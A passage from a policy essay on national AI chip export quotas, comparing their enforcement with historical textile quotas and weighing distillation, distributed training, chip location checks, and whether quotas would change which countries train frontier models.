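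It is much weaker when the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is just as dangerous when someone else has a better one. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how falling costs give more people a reason to acquire such an ability, and concludes that export controls can delay its spread for a limited time, which governments should use to build other defences.

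### Learning from stronger models

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. This saves computation because the weaker model learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, got 72.6% of the answers right on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model that had the same starting point but learned by trial and error.

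A chip quota does not stop this, because the developer needs access to the stronger model, not to the chips that trained it. If the stronger model's parameters are public, the developer can download them. Otherwise, the developer has to buy answers from a company that usually forbids this use in its terms and can close the developer's account.

Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind the frontier, since somebody has to train the stronger model first. Frontier developers also use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But distillation weakens their commercial position, because a rival can copy part of an expensive model's ability within months of its release.

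### One training run in several countries

If a developer can't put enough chips in one country, it can try to train one model in several. Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it requires constant communication. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 30 to 500 steps. The sites then send each other only the overall change, combine the changes and start again from the same parameters. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of 500.

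The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of 1.5.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run over the ordinary internet, measured by computation. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained separate copies of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, which the software had compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were computing about 94.5% of the time, though this figure doesn't count any efficiency lost because the copies drifted apart.

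The resulting model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, around 1/650 as many as in the earlier 100,000-chip example. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have about 360 H100e between them, so a single buyer could have imported all the chips under the small-order exemption.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports training a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on 48 older chips spread across five American data centres. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The developers stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it tested the method but did not produce a finished model.

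Epoch AI thinks runs of this kind could grow a lot but probably won't reach the frontier this decade, mainly because their organisers can't gather enough chips. Training across a few large, well-connected data centres is a more serious way round a quota. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. In tests on Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

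A developer that could use the whole quotas of eight middle-tier countries would have about 400,000 H100e. After Epoch AI's 1.5-fold loss, it could match the earlier run of 100,000 H100s for 90 days in about five weeks. Of the lawful responses discussed here, this is the most likely to get a developer under a quota to the frontier. It would be hard to arrange because other buyers in each country would also want the chips. Nobody has published a run of this kind near that scale. The Diffusion Rule's country quotas would not have prohibited it, but the rule's separate training limit would have required validated companies to get permission.

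Developers with many more chips can use the same methods. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that Google trained its Gemini models across several sites. Very large developers also gain protection against breakdowns, which smaller ones hardly need. If each chip fails about once a year, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations in which such a system did useful work 40% of the time as a single unit, but 86% of the time when divided into 16 groups that could keep working when others failed. With 150,000 chips, the same division raised the figure only from 88% to 99%.

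## Checking compliance with a quota

Inspectors can catch falsely declared origins and destinations, and goods that never reach the place listed on their papers. American customs officers did this for textiles for decades, and much of their method could carry over to chips. Inspectors can't act against a clothing factory that has really moved to Bangladesh, or a developer who has learned to train with fewer chips, because neither breaks a rule.

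### Stamps, records and factory visits

The first check on textile quotas was a stamp, called a visa, that an official in the exporting country put on a shipment's invoice or export licence. American officers looked for the visa before they let the goods in and counted them against that country's quota. The visa stopped firms that had no licence, but some firms used counterfeit visas, and a Macau firm with a genuine licence could use it for sweaters made in China.

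Customs officers could rarely tell whether a textile shipment was illegal by inspecting it. According to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Faces Challenges in Addressing Illegal Textile Transshipment* (2004), a resewn label might look suspicious, but an illegal T-shirt usually looks the same as a legal one. Officers therefore asked the importer for the factory's production records and kept the goods out if the records did not arrive within 30 days.

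Customs also sent teams to the factories to check whether each one could have made as much as it had shipped, and whether it had records for particular shipments. The teams went to suspected transit countries instead of China or India, because a closed factory, or one without the right machines, is evidence that its goods came from somewhere else.

Between 2000 and 2003 the teams made 42 trips to 22 countries and visited about 1,700 factories. About half had "serious problems", a category that also included factories that were closed, refused entry or merely seemed high-risk. Customs chose factories it already suspected, so this share is not an estimate of how common fraud was.

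### What Customs caught in 2002

Analysts in New York decided where to look by watching for quotas that were nearly full and for sudden surges of the same product from countries with unused quota. They also used tips and the results of earlier visits. In a typical year they rated 16 countries as high-risk, and teams visited 11 of them. The teams' findings became alerts in the ports' computer system, which flagged later shipments from the same factories.

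| Stage | Shipments in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Arrived | more than 3 million |
| Flagged as high-risk | 2,482 |
| Reviewed | about 1,900 |
| Excluded from the country | 455 |
| Led to a penalty | 45 |
| Seized | 24 |

Customs flagged less than 0.1% of shipments. (The figure of less than 0.01% in the study's summary is a slip.) It excluded 24% of those it reviewed, but an exclusion meant only that the importer had failed to prove where the goods came from. About 1% of reviews ended in a seizure, which required evidence that somebody had broken the law. The true share of violations among the reviewed shipments could be anywhere between about 1% and 24%, or higher if some forged records passed. Nobody can extend these figures to the other 3 million shipments, although a small random sample would have helped a lot in estimating violations among them. GAO notes that Customs had no reliable estimate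 of illegal transshipment.

The excluded goods were worth $20 million, out of $81 billion of textile and clothing imports that year. Customs still considered exclusion a better deterrent than a fine, because the importer lost goods that shops were waiting for, often for a particular season. Fines could be small. One company that had imported $600,000 of transshipped jeans paid $53,000 in civil penalties. Two large court cases took seven and ten years.

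Enforcement was also slower than it needed to be, and the delay could easily have been shortened. Headquarters took an average of 2.3 months to approve a team's report, and until then it generally did not enter alerts for factories that looked high-risk but where there was no clear evidence of evasion. Such alerts made up more than a third of the total. By the time officers saw them, most of the clothes that had arrived in the meantime had probably been sold. Customs changed this in 2005, and in the 2007 financial year its teams visited 671 factories, according to GAO.

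### Goods moving under bond

Importers could avoid these checks by never formally importing the goods. American law lets a container land in Los Angeles and travel to another port, or out of the country, before anyone charges duty or counts it against a quota. The carrier posts a bond, a financial guarantee that the goods will arrive. In one kind of fraud, a carrier declared that clothes were going to Mexico, handed in false papers showing that they had left, and delivered them to an American buyer.

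GAO found that Customs could hardly track goods shipped under bond. Of the ports it surveyed, 80% did not track these shipments after they left, and 70% had never used the computer reports that listed overdue ones. Carriers had 30 days to deliver and could often change the destination without telling anyone. They needed permission to change the destination of textiles, but officials at three busy ports either did not know this or found it too hard to enforce. Officials in New York estimated that they inspected less than 2% of goods under bond.

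Carriers' bonds were usually $25,000 to $50,000 a year, and Customs could not collect more than the bond for a breach. A carrier that diverted $1 million worth of clothes therefore risked at most $50,000, and officials sometimes reduced the penalty to as little as $500. From October 2003, Customs required carriers to present goods bound for export before it certified that the goods had left, though officials at some ports doubted they had enough staff to check them all.

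### Charging goods to another quota

When Customs could prove that sweaters with Macau labels came from China, the US government could subtract them from China's quota, which is called a charge-back. An American statement in a British Foreign Office file, *Most-favoured-nation status for China impact on Hong Kong* (1991), reports that the United States had charged more than $85 million in falsely labelled goods to China's quotas and was preparing charges for about $14 million more. The American and Chinese governments had held talks on the subject four times since August 1990.

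China responded with rules against re-exporting clothes through third countries to places with which it had textile agreements, and with punishments for firms that broke these rules. The statement attributes this response to the charges, which is plausible, but the American administration was defending its China policy at the time and had a reason to show that pressure worked. The fraud continued, since the United States was still charging goods back ten years later.

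From 1994 to 2001, charge-backs totaled $139 million, all against China and Pakistan. That is a little over 1% of US imports from China in 2002 alone. Charge-backs were rare because they required more proof than exclusions. An officer could exclude a shirt because its Macau label was doubtful, but to charge it to China, the government had to show that it was Chinese. If it succeeded, it could charge three times the amount.

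Vietnam's 2003 agreement let the United States reduce Vietnam's quota by the amount of any transshipped goods it found, because negotiators had based the quota on recent trade and any Chinese clothes with Vietnamese labels could have enlarged it. Vietnam had faced no American textile quotas since gaining normal trade status in December 2001, and its monthly sales to the United States rose from about $4 million to a peak of $349 million in July 2003. In August 2003 Customs visited 102 Vietnamese factories. Six were closed or refused entry, forgers had used the names of 13, and Customs rated 18 as high-risk.

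### Why Hong Kong policed itself

Hong Kong's government helped American officers check its trade, which they could not have done alone. Hong Kong made it a crime to claim a false Hong Kong origin for textiles, and its courts convicted about 500 offenders between 1997 and October 2003. Hong Kong officials also followed up the findings of factory visits they made jointly with the Americans, and cancelled or suspended export licences.

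The best figures come from just after the main quotas ended, when new limits on Chinese clothes still gave firms a reason to relabel them. Hong Kong Customs' *Textiles Control System* reports that officers examined 36,311 consignments in surprise checks in 2005 and found 343 cases of illegal transshipment, or about 1%. That is roughly 19 times as many consignments as American ports reviewed in 2002. Officers also audited 441 factories over two years. They prosecuted nine but suspended 276 from the licensing system.

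Suspension was quick because no court had to convict anyone, and expensive because the firm lost the use of licences that were worth a lot of money under the quotas. The government had its own reason to act. Hong Kong Customs states openly that it wanted trading partners to keep their markets open to Hong Kong's goods. American pressure also mattered. Hong Kong let American officers observe factory checks only after Washington announced in 1996 that it could ban goods from any factory that refused a visit, and even then it did not let them see the firms' books.

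Protecting quota for honest firms was probably a weaker motive. Fewer than half of Hong Kong's American quotas were binding, so in many categories relabelled Chinese goods used up quota that no one else wanted.

A country hosting AI chips would have a similar reason to stop some violations but not others. Malaysian buyers would probably complain if traders sent part of their quota to China. But extra chips smuggled into Malaysia would help local data centres, so the government would have reason to stop them only if it feared the American response. Without a quota, Malaysian companies have less reason to complain even about diversion to China, because they can apply for more chips to replace those that traders divert. Malaysia's seizures of servers suggest that fear of losing future supplies can be enough to prompt some enforcement.

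### What BIS can check

In an end-use check, BIS visits a foreign buyer to see whether chips are where the licence says they should be. These visits need skilled staff, and BIS is short of money for them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. They think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. That sum would buy about 13,000 H100s, and it would have to cover every kind of product BIS controls.

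Sellers therefore have to do much of the checking. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and they must investigate warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business. But a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia is not responsible for a reseller's actions unless Nvidia knew the reseller planned to divert the chips.

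These records would have been a poor basis for a country quota. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* doubts that BIS could have kept an up-to-date count for each country. Early applications would have made the count less accurate, because a company might end up buying a different amount from the one on its licence. For small orders, BIS relied on each buyer to report how much of its allowance it had used. A buyer that had used it all could ask another company to order more on its behalf, and the exporter would probably not find out.

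Inspectors need to know which chips should be in the building. Export records show the total a company has received over the years, but not what it still has. BIS requires approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but most other buyers have no such duty.

Even inspectors with a good list can be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working copies of servers with serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine the stickers for tampering. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret key stored inside it.

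They also suggest asking owners to send in a few chips, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would ship each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and return it. This sounds disruptive, but data centres already replace chips that fail, at a rate of about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study. The sample could be small:

chance of catching a diversion = 1 − (share of chips still in place)^(number requested)

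If a company has diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 30 chips has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has diverted 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and officials would need to request about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. The method also assumes that the company can't get the missing chips back in time or send convincing fakes.

### Finding a chip from signal delay

Location verification lets officials check a chip without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered. The delay limits how far away it can be:

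maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, since the network may be busy.

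Variable delays are the main technical difficulty. The server has to allow for the slowest honest replies, and every extra millisecond lets a smuggler relay signals from 100 kilometres farther away. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated checks over mobile networks. On ordinary 5G, honest replies took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds, and the system rejected every relayed reply only when the chip was 2,000 kilometres away. A faster 5G service, with the radio built into the chip's package, cut that distance to 300 kilometres. This design would need new hardware, and the simulation had only one chip on each base station.

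False alarms are easier to handle. If the limit rejects one honest reply in a thousand, daily checks on 50,000 chips will produce about 50 false alarms a day. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only after it failed nine of its last 1,000 checks, and an honest chip would almost never fail that many.

Delay measurements can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which matters most for smuggling, but not to check every country's quota. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are on opposite sides of a narrow strait, so a chip counted against one country's quota could be in the other without being detected this way. Officials would need to know the data centre's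 address and visit it occasionally.

Knowing a chip's exact location does not identify its owner, its user or the purpose of the work. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a Malaysian bank or a developer in Beijing is renting it. A chip also cannot reply while it is packed in a crate, so the method misses diversion between the factory and the data centre. Clothes moving under bond were similarly hard to follow because they were between two checkpoints.

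Cost is a weak objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the timing servers. Even the highest figure is about the price of 370 H100s. Evasion is a more serious worry, because a smuggler could use a fast private fibre line to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, or take control of one of the servers.

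The chip industry's trade group has also called the tracking requirements in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says the company's representatives privately told him it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, but Nvidia has put nothing in writing. Others have already built a basic version for the H100, so tracking is possible, though it may not work against a determined smuggler.

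Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. Operators can switch the software off, but those that do may now find it harder to buy Nvidia's next chips.

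### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the proposed law, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Supporters then moved to add it, with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

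*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan its last required approval on 3 December 2026. Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill, so location checks were close to becoming law but not yet compulsory.

The act may not lead to location tracking. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lets it choose among several, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company might know when to expect inspectors. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules.

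### Which textile methods would work for chips

Of the methods used to enforce textile quotas, factory visits transfer best to compute. A chip should still be in the data centre years later, with its own serial number and secret key, whereas shirts leave the factory for good and inspectors can only check whether it could have made them. Inspectors can also compare a site's chips with its electricity use, much as they compared sewing machines with shipments. A full quota of 49,900 H100s would need about 70 megawatts. Power use is only a rough check, though, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

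Targeting should work better too, since there are far fewer chip shipments than clothing shipments. Matching licences to imports would work less well. The United States counted clothes at its own border, but for chips it would need import records from every country with a quota, including some that would prefer not to detect chips above their quota.

Charge-backs would have to work differently, because most diverted chips go to China, which would have no quota to charge. The Vietnamese version is a closer model. If American officials found that 5,000 chips licensed for Malaysia had gone to China, they could subtract 5,000 from Malaysia's quota.

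Charging diverted chips against the host country's quota would give its government a direct reason to look for diversion, and officials would not have to prove anyone's intent. The charge would also be easy to scale. If officials find only a quarter of diverted chips, as Epoch AI assumes, deducting one chip from the quota for each one found removes one for every four diverted. A triple charge removes three, and a fourfold charge would, on average, match the number diverted.

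But the charge would fall mainly on honest buyers, as the American threat to Macau's textile agreement did. It could also make governments less willing to report what they find. If every seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport reduced Malaysia's quota, Malaysian customs would have a reason to make fewer, so a sensible rule would exempt diversion that the host country reported itself. Large cases would be harder to deal with, because a country can't lose more than its whole quota, and the Supermicro servers alone would have wiped out nearly three countries' quotas.

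It would probably be fairer to deduct lost chips from the company's allowance before deducting them from the country's quota. Under the Diffusion Rule, a validated company would have had its own allowance, and losing part of it would have hurt the business that had failed to look after its chips. But a shell company has no allowance to lose and can simply close. When chips are lost through a shell company, the country's quota may be the only one left to reduce, and I would reduce it only where the government had ignored warnings or refused inspections.

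## Would a quota change who trains frontier models?

A national compute quota changes who trains frontier models only if five things are true at once:

1. Frontier training takes more computing power than the quota allows.
2. Somebody in the capped country would otherwise train at the frontier.
3. The quota reaches that developer wherever it does its computing.
4. Leakage is small compared with the gap between the quota and the frontier.
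5. The gap lasts.

If any of the five conditions fails, a quota can still raise prices and annoy allies, but it won't change who trains frontier models. Even if each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third.

### What a full quota can train

Suppose one developer gets a country's whole quota under the Diffusion Rule, 49,900 H100s, and runs them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that:

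49,900 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The table repeats the calculation for the rule's larger allowances and for the three largest data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2026.

| Computing power | H100e | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Country quota | 49,900 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Country quota, doubled by a government agreement | 99,800 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
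| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which a full quota of chips would need about 290 days to perform. A validated company with 320,000 H100e could do it in 45 days, though it would have needed permission under the Diffusion Rule's separate limit on training. The estimate is rough because, as Epoch AI notes, xAI's public statements are often vague.

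Developers have probably done larger runs since then without publishing the figures. According to a SpaceX filing from May 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was then training at Colossus 2. It probably did not use the whole site, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users. But even a third of the site's present capacity could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times a country quota.

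### Final runs and the work behind them

Many leading models take far less computation to train than the biggest sites could supply. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Still, Anthropic says the models that stayed within 10²⁶ operations include some that advanced the frontier, and a country could perform that many operations on its quota in two months.

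This weakens the case that a quota of 49,900 H100e would keep a country away from the frontier. The best counterargument is that the final training run is only a small part of the work. At the same efficiency, 10²⁶ operations in 100 days take about 29,000 H100e. Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would have used only 2.4% of them.

The other chips mostly serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. With 1.74 million H100e, OpenAI would have had about 870,000 for research, equal to 17 country quotas. A developer that divided a full quota the same way would have at most 12,500 H100e for final runs, enough for about 4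 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

Even rich developers avoid putting most of their chips into one run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips for three months.

A full quota is probably enough for the final run of a very good model, but far too small for the research that leading developers do beforehand. A follower can skip some of that research by copying published methods or learning from stronger models. A developer that wants to advance the frontier has to do its own experiments, and the quota would severely limit those.

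### Who would train at the frontier?

Few developers in middle-tier countries have come close to training a frontier model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1 in 2021 with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3 had. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute followed with Falcon 180B in 2023, and Swiss universities released Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, in 2025.

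A common rule of thumb gives the size of such runs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A country using its full quota could repeat that training in just over two days. Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take under four days. The quota would not have stopped either project, since both were already well below it, probably because of limited money.

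Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2 in August 2026 comes to about $32,000 per H100e, including buildings and power equipment. At that price, filling a country quota would cost about $1.6 billion, and matching Colossus 2 at its present size would cost about $47 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. They conclude that countries with little AI industry of their own can't train models at the leaders' pace.

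Since nobody enforced the quotas, there is also some direct evidence of what middle-tier countries do without them. These are four large sites in Epoch AI's data, with the Malaysian figure from Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*:

| Site | H100e | Multiple of the country quota | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 (October 2026) | 12 | unknown | unknown |
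| Stargate UAE | 250,000 (expected December 2026) | 5 | G42 | OpenAI |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 (May 2026) | 1.7 | Oracle | not listed |
| Start Campus Sines, Portugal | 32,000 (April 2026) | 0.6 | Nscale | Microsoft |

Another Epoch AI table puts Nusajaya at 490,000, so the first row is approximate. The Malaysian site alone could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, four times as many as training Grok 4 took. Malaysia has still not produced a frontier developer. Satellite pictures in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* show another site in the same state, Sedenak Tech Park, which was a textile complex in 2020 and now has data centres for companies including ByteDance. As with the Maldives' clothing factories, the foreign companies brought their own customers and kept most of the skilled work.

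The serious candidates are therefore a handful of rich or technically strong countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Israel, India and Singapore. The Emirati company G42 seems best placed, with money, chips and government backing, but it is building its largest site for OpenAI. In most other middle-tier countries, almost certainly nobody would train frontier models even without a quota.

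### Developers that compute abroad

A quota that counts chips by location would not cover chips that a developer rents in another country. The Emirati company G42 already rents abroad. Epoch AI lists it, along with Anthropic, as a user of the Lake Mariner data centre in New York State, which was projected to have the equivalent of 270,000 H100 chips by the end of October 2026. G42's computing there would not count against an Emirati quota.

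A Diplomat article that is otherwise very critical of the Diffusion Rule argues that the rule's limit on training runs closed this route too. But if Anthropic's statement is accurate, the initial limit of 10²⁶ operations would have let a company like G42 or a Polish start-up rent enough computing power to train a model as large as most of the Claude models of 2026.

BIS could have lowered the limit, but that would have caught many more ordinary customers. A country quota alone can't be adjusted in this way to cover computing done abroad.

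### Leakage and what the leaders have

Leakage can look small or large depending on the comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, less than 5% of what Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own together. Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A news item on the same data, reposted by longform.social, lists just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

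But companies that own chips rent many of them out, so the chips a developer can use are a better comparison. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Number of country quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 24 |
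| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 20 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 12 |

Together, the smuggled chips amount to slightly more than SpaceXAI had. A developer that owned them all and ran them in one place would be a frontier developer by this measure.

In practice, many buyers share the smuggled chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145,000 H100e if it is to finish in 100 days, so a developer with a full quota would need another 95,000. If a typical smuggler sells 2,000 H100s a year, as in the earlier resale calculation, the developer would have to buy everything that 47 smugglers sold in a year. It would also have to assemble the chips in one building without anyone noticing. A state could organise this, but a private company in a country that wants good relations with Washington probably couldn't.

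Smuggling therefore adds little compute compared with the gap facing a developer in most capped countries. Lawful leakage can be much larger, because a developer can rent a whole cluster at once. Tencent's reported contract in Japan, at about 34,000 H100e, would alone add two thirds to a country quota.

### Concentration without a quota

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Country quotas were never enforced in that period, so the concentration had other causes.

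Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other work. Still, the medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e, more than the combined quotas of a hundred middle-tier countries for 2025 through 2027.

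The leaders are also outbidding everyone else. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent the year before. A start-up in Warsaw that wants 100,000 chips has to compete with buyers like these. By May, rental prices had risen about 30% that year.

High prices already exclude nearly all the developers that a country quota would exclude. The quota would make a difference only for the few developers, mostly in the Gulf, that have the money but lack permission.

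### Does the gap last?

The gap in raw computing power between a fixed quota and the frontier has grown very quickly. When BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records was Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100e, or two country quotas. The largest now has the equivalent of 30 quotas. Epoch AI expects a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100e, or 70 quotas, in November 2027, just before the three-year allowance would run out.

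The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total has grown at the same pace since 2022, about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the recent growth in quarterly sales. If it continued, a fixed quota equal to 0.3% of the world's stock in January 2026 would be 0.03% two years later.

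BIS raised the allowances of validated companies each year. The Diplomat quotes the rule as aiming to keep them about 12 months behind the cluster size BIS expected frontier training to need. They would have fallen further behind. The allowance reached 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 16 months after the largest site did, and 270,000 at the end of 2026, about 18 months after the largest site.

The gap in ability is much smaller than the gap in chips. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, although Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. By the earlier formula for delay,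 a developer with a thirtieth of the leader's compute should be about 10 months behind even if algorithms improve 60-fold a year, and about three years behind if they improve threefold. Three factors probably each explain part of the shorter lag: efficiency improves very quickly, Chinese developers have more computing power than it seems, and they learn a lot from other companies' models.

Growth at the frontier may also slow. According to Epoch AI's article on frontier developers, spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic could use most of the world's AI computing power within about five years if they kept growing faster than the industry. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. A fixed quota would then fall behind the frontier more slowly, and better algorithms would keep making each chip within it more useful.

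### Training a model and using one

A country that can't train a frontier model may still be able to use one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the leading open models take up about a terabyte. Thirteen H100s have enough memory for that. If each copy runs on two standard servers, or 16 chips in total, a country using its full quota could run about 3,100 copies at once, each serving many users.

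That would have been plenty for a small country. The quota came to one H100 for every 13 people in Luxembourg, but one for every 28,000 in India. Indian companies would have had to rely heavily on foreign data centres, which the quota permitted.

Open models are not perfect substitutes for closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026. In 41 tests of attacks on browser software, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A four-month average delay can therefore greatly understate the gap on the hardest tasks, including the ones a government might care about most.

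Access to closed models depends on decisions unrelated to chip quotas. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it temporarily withdrew the models everywhere, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries can realistically aim to control how they run models, but mostly can't expect to train their own frontier models.

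A government that imposed a country quota to keep dangerous abilities away from foreigners would therefore restrict the wrong thing. It would also have to control the models themselves, and it can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

### The best case for each side

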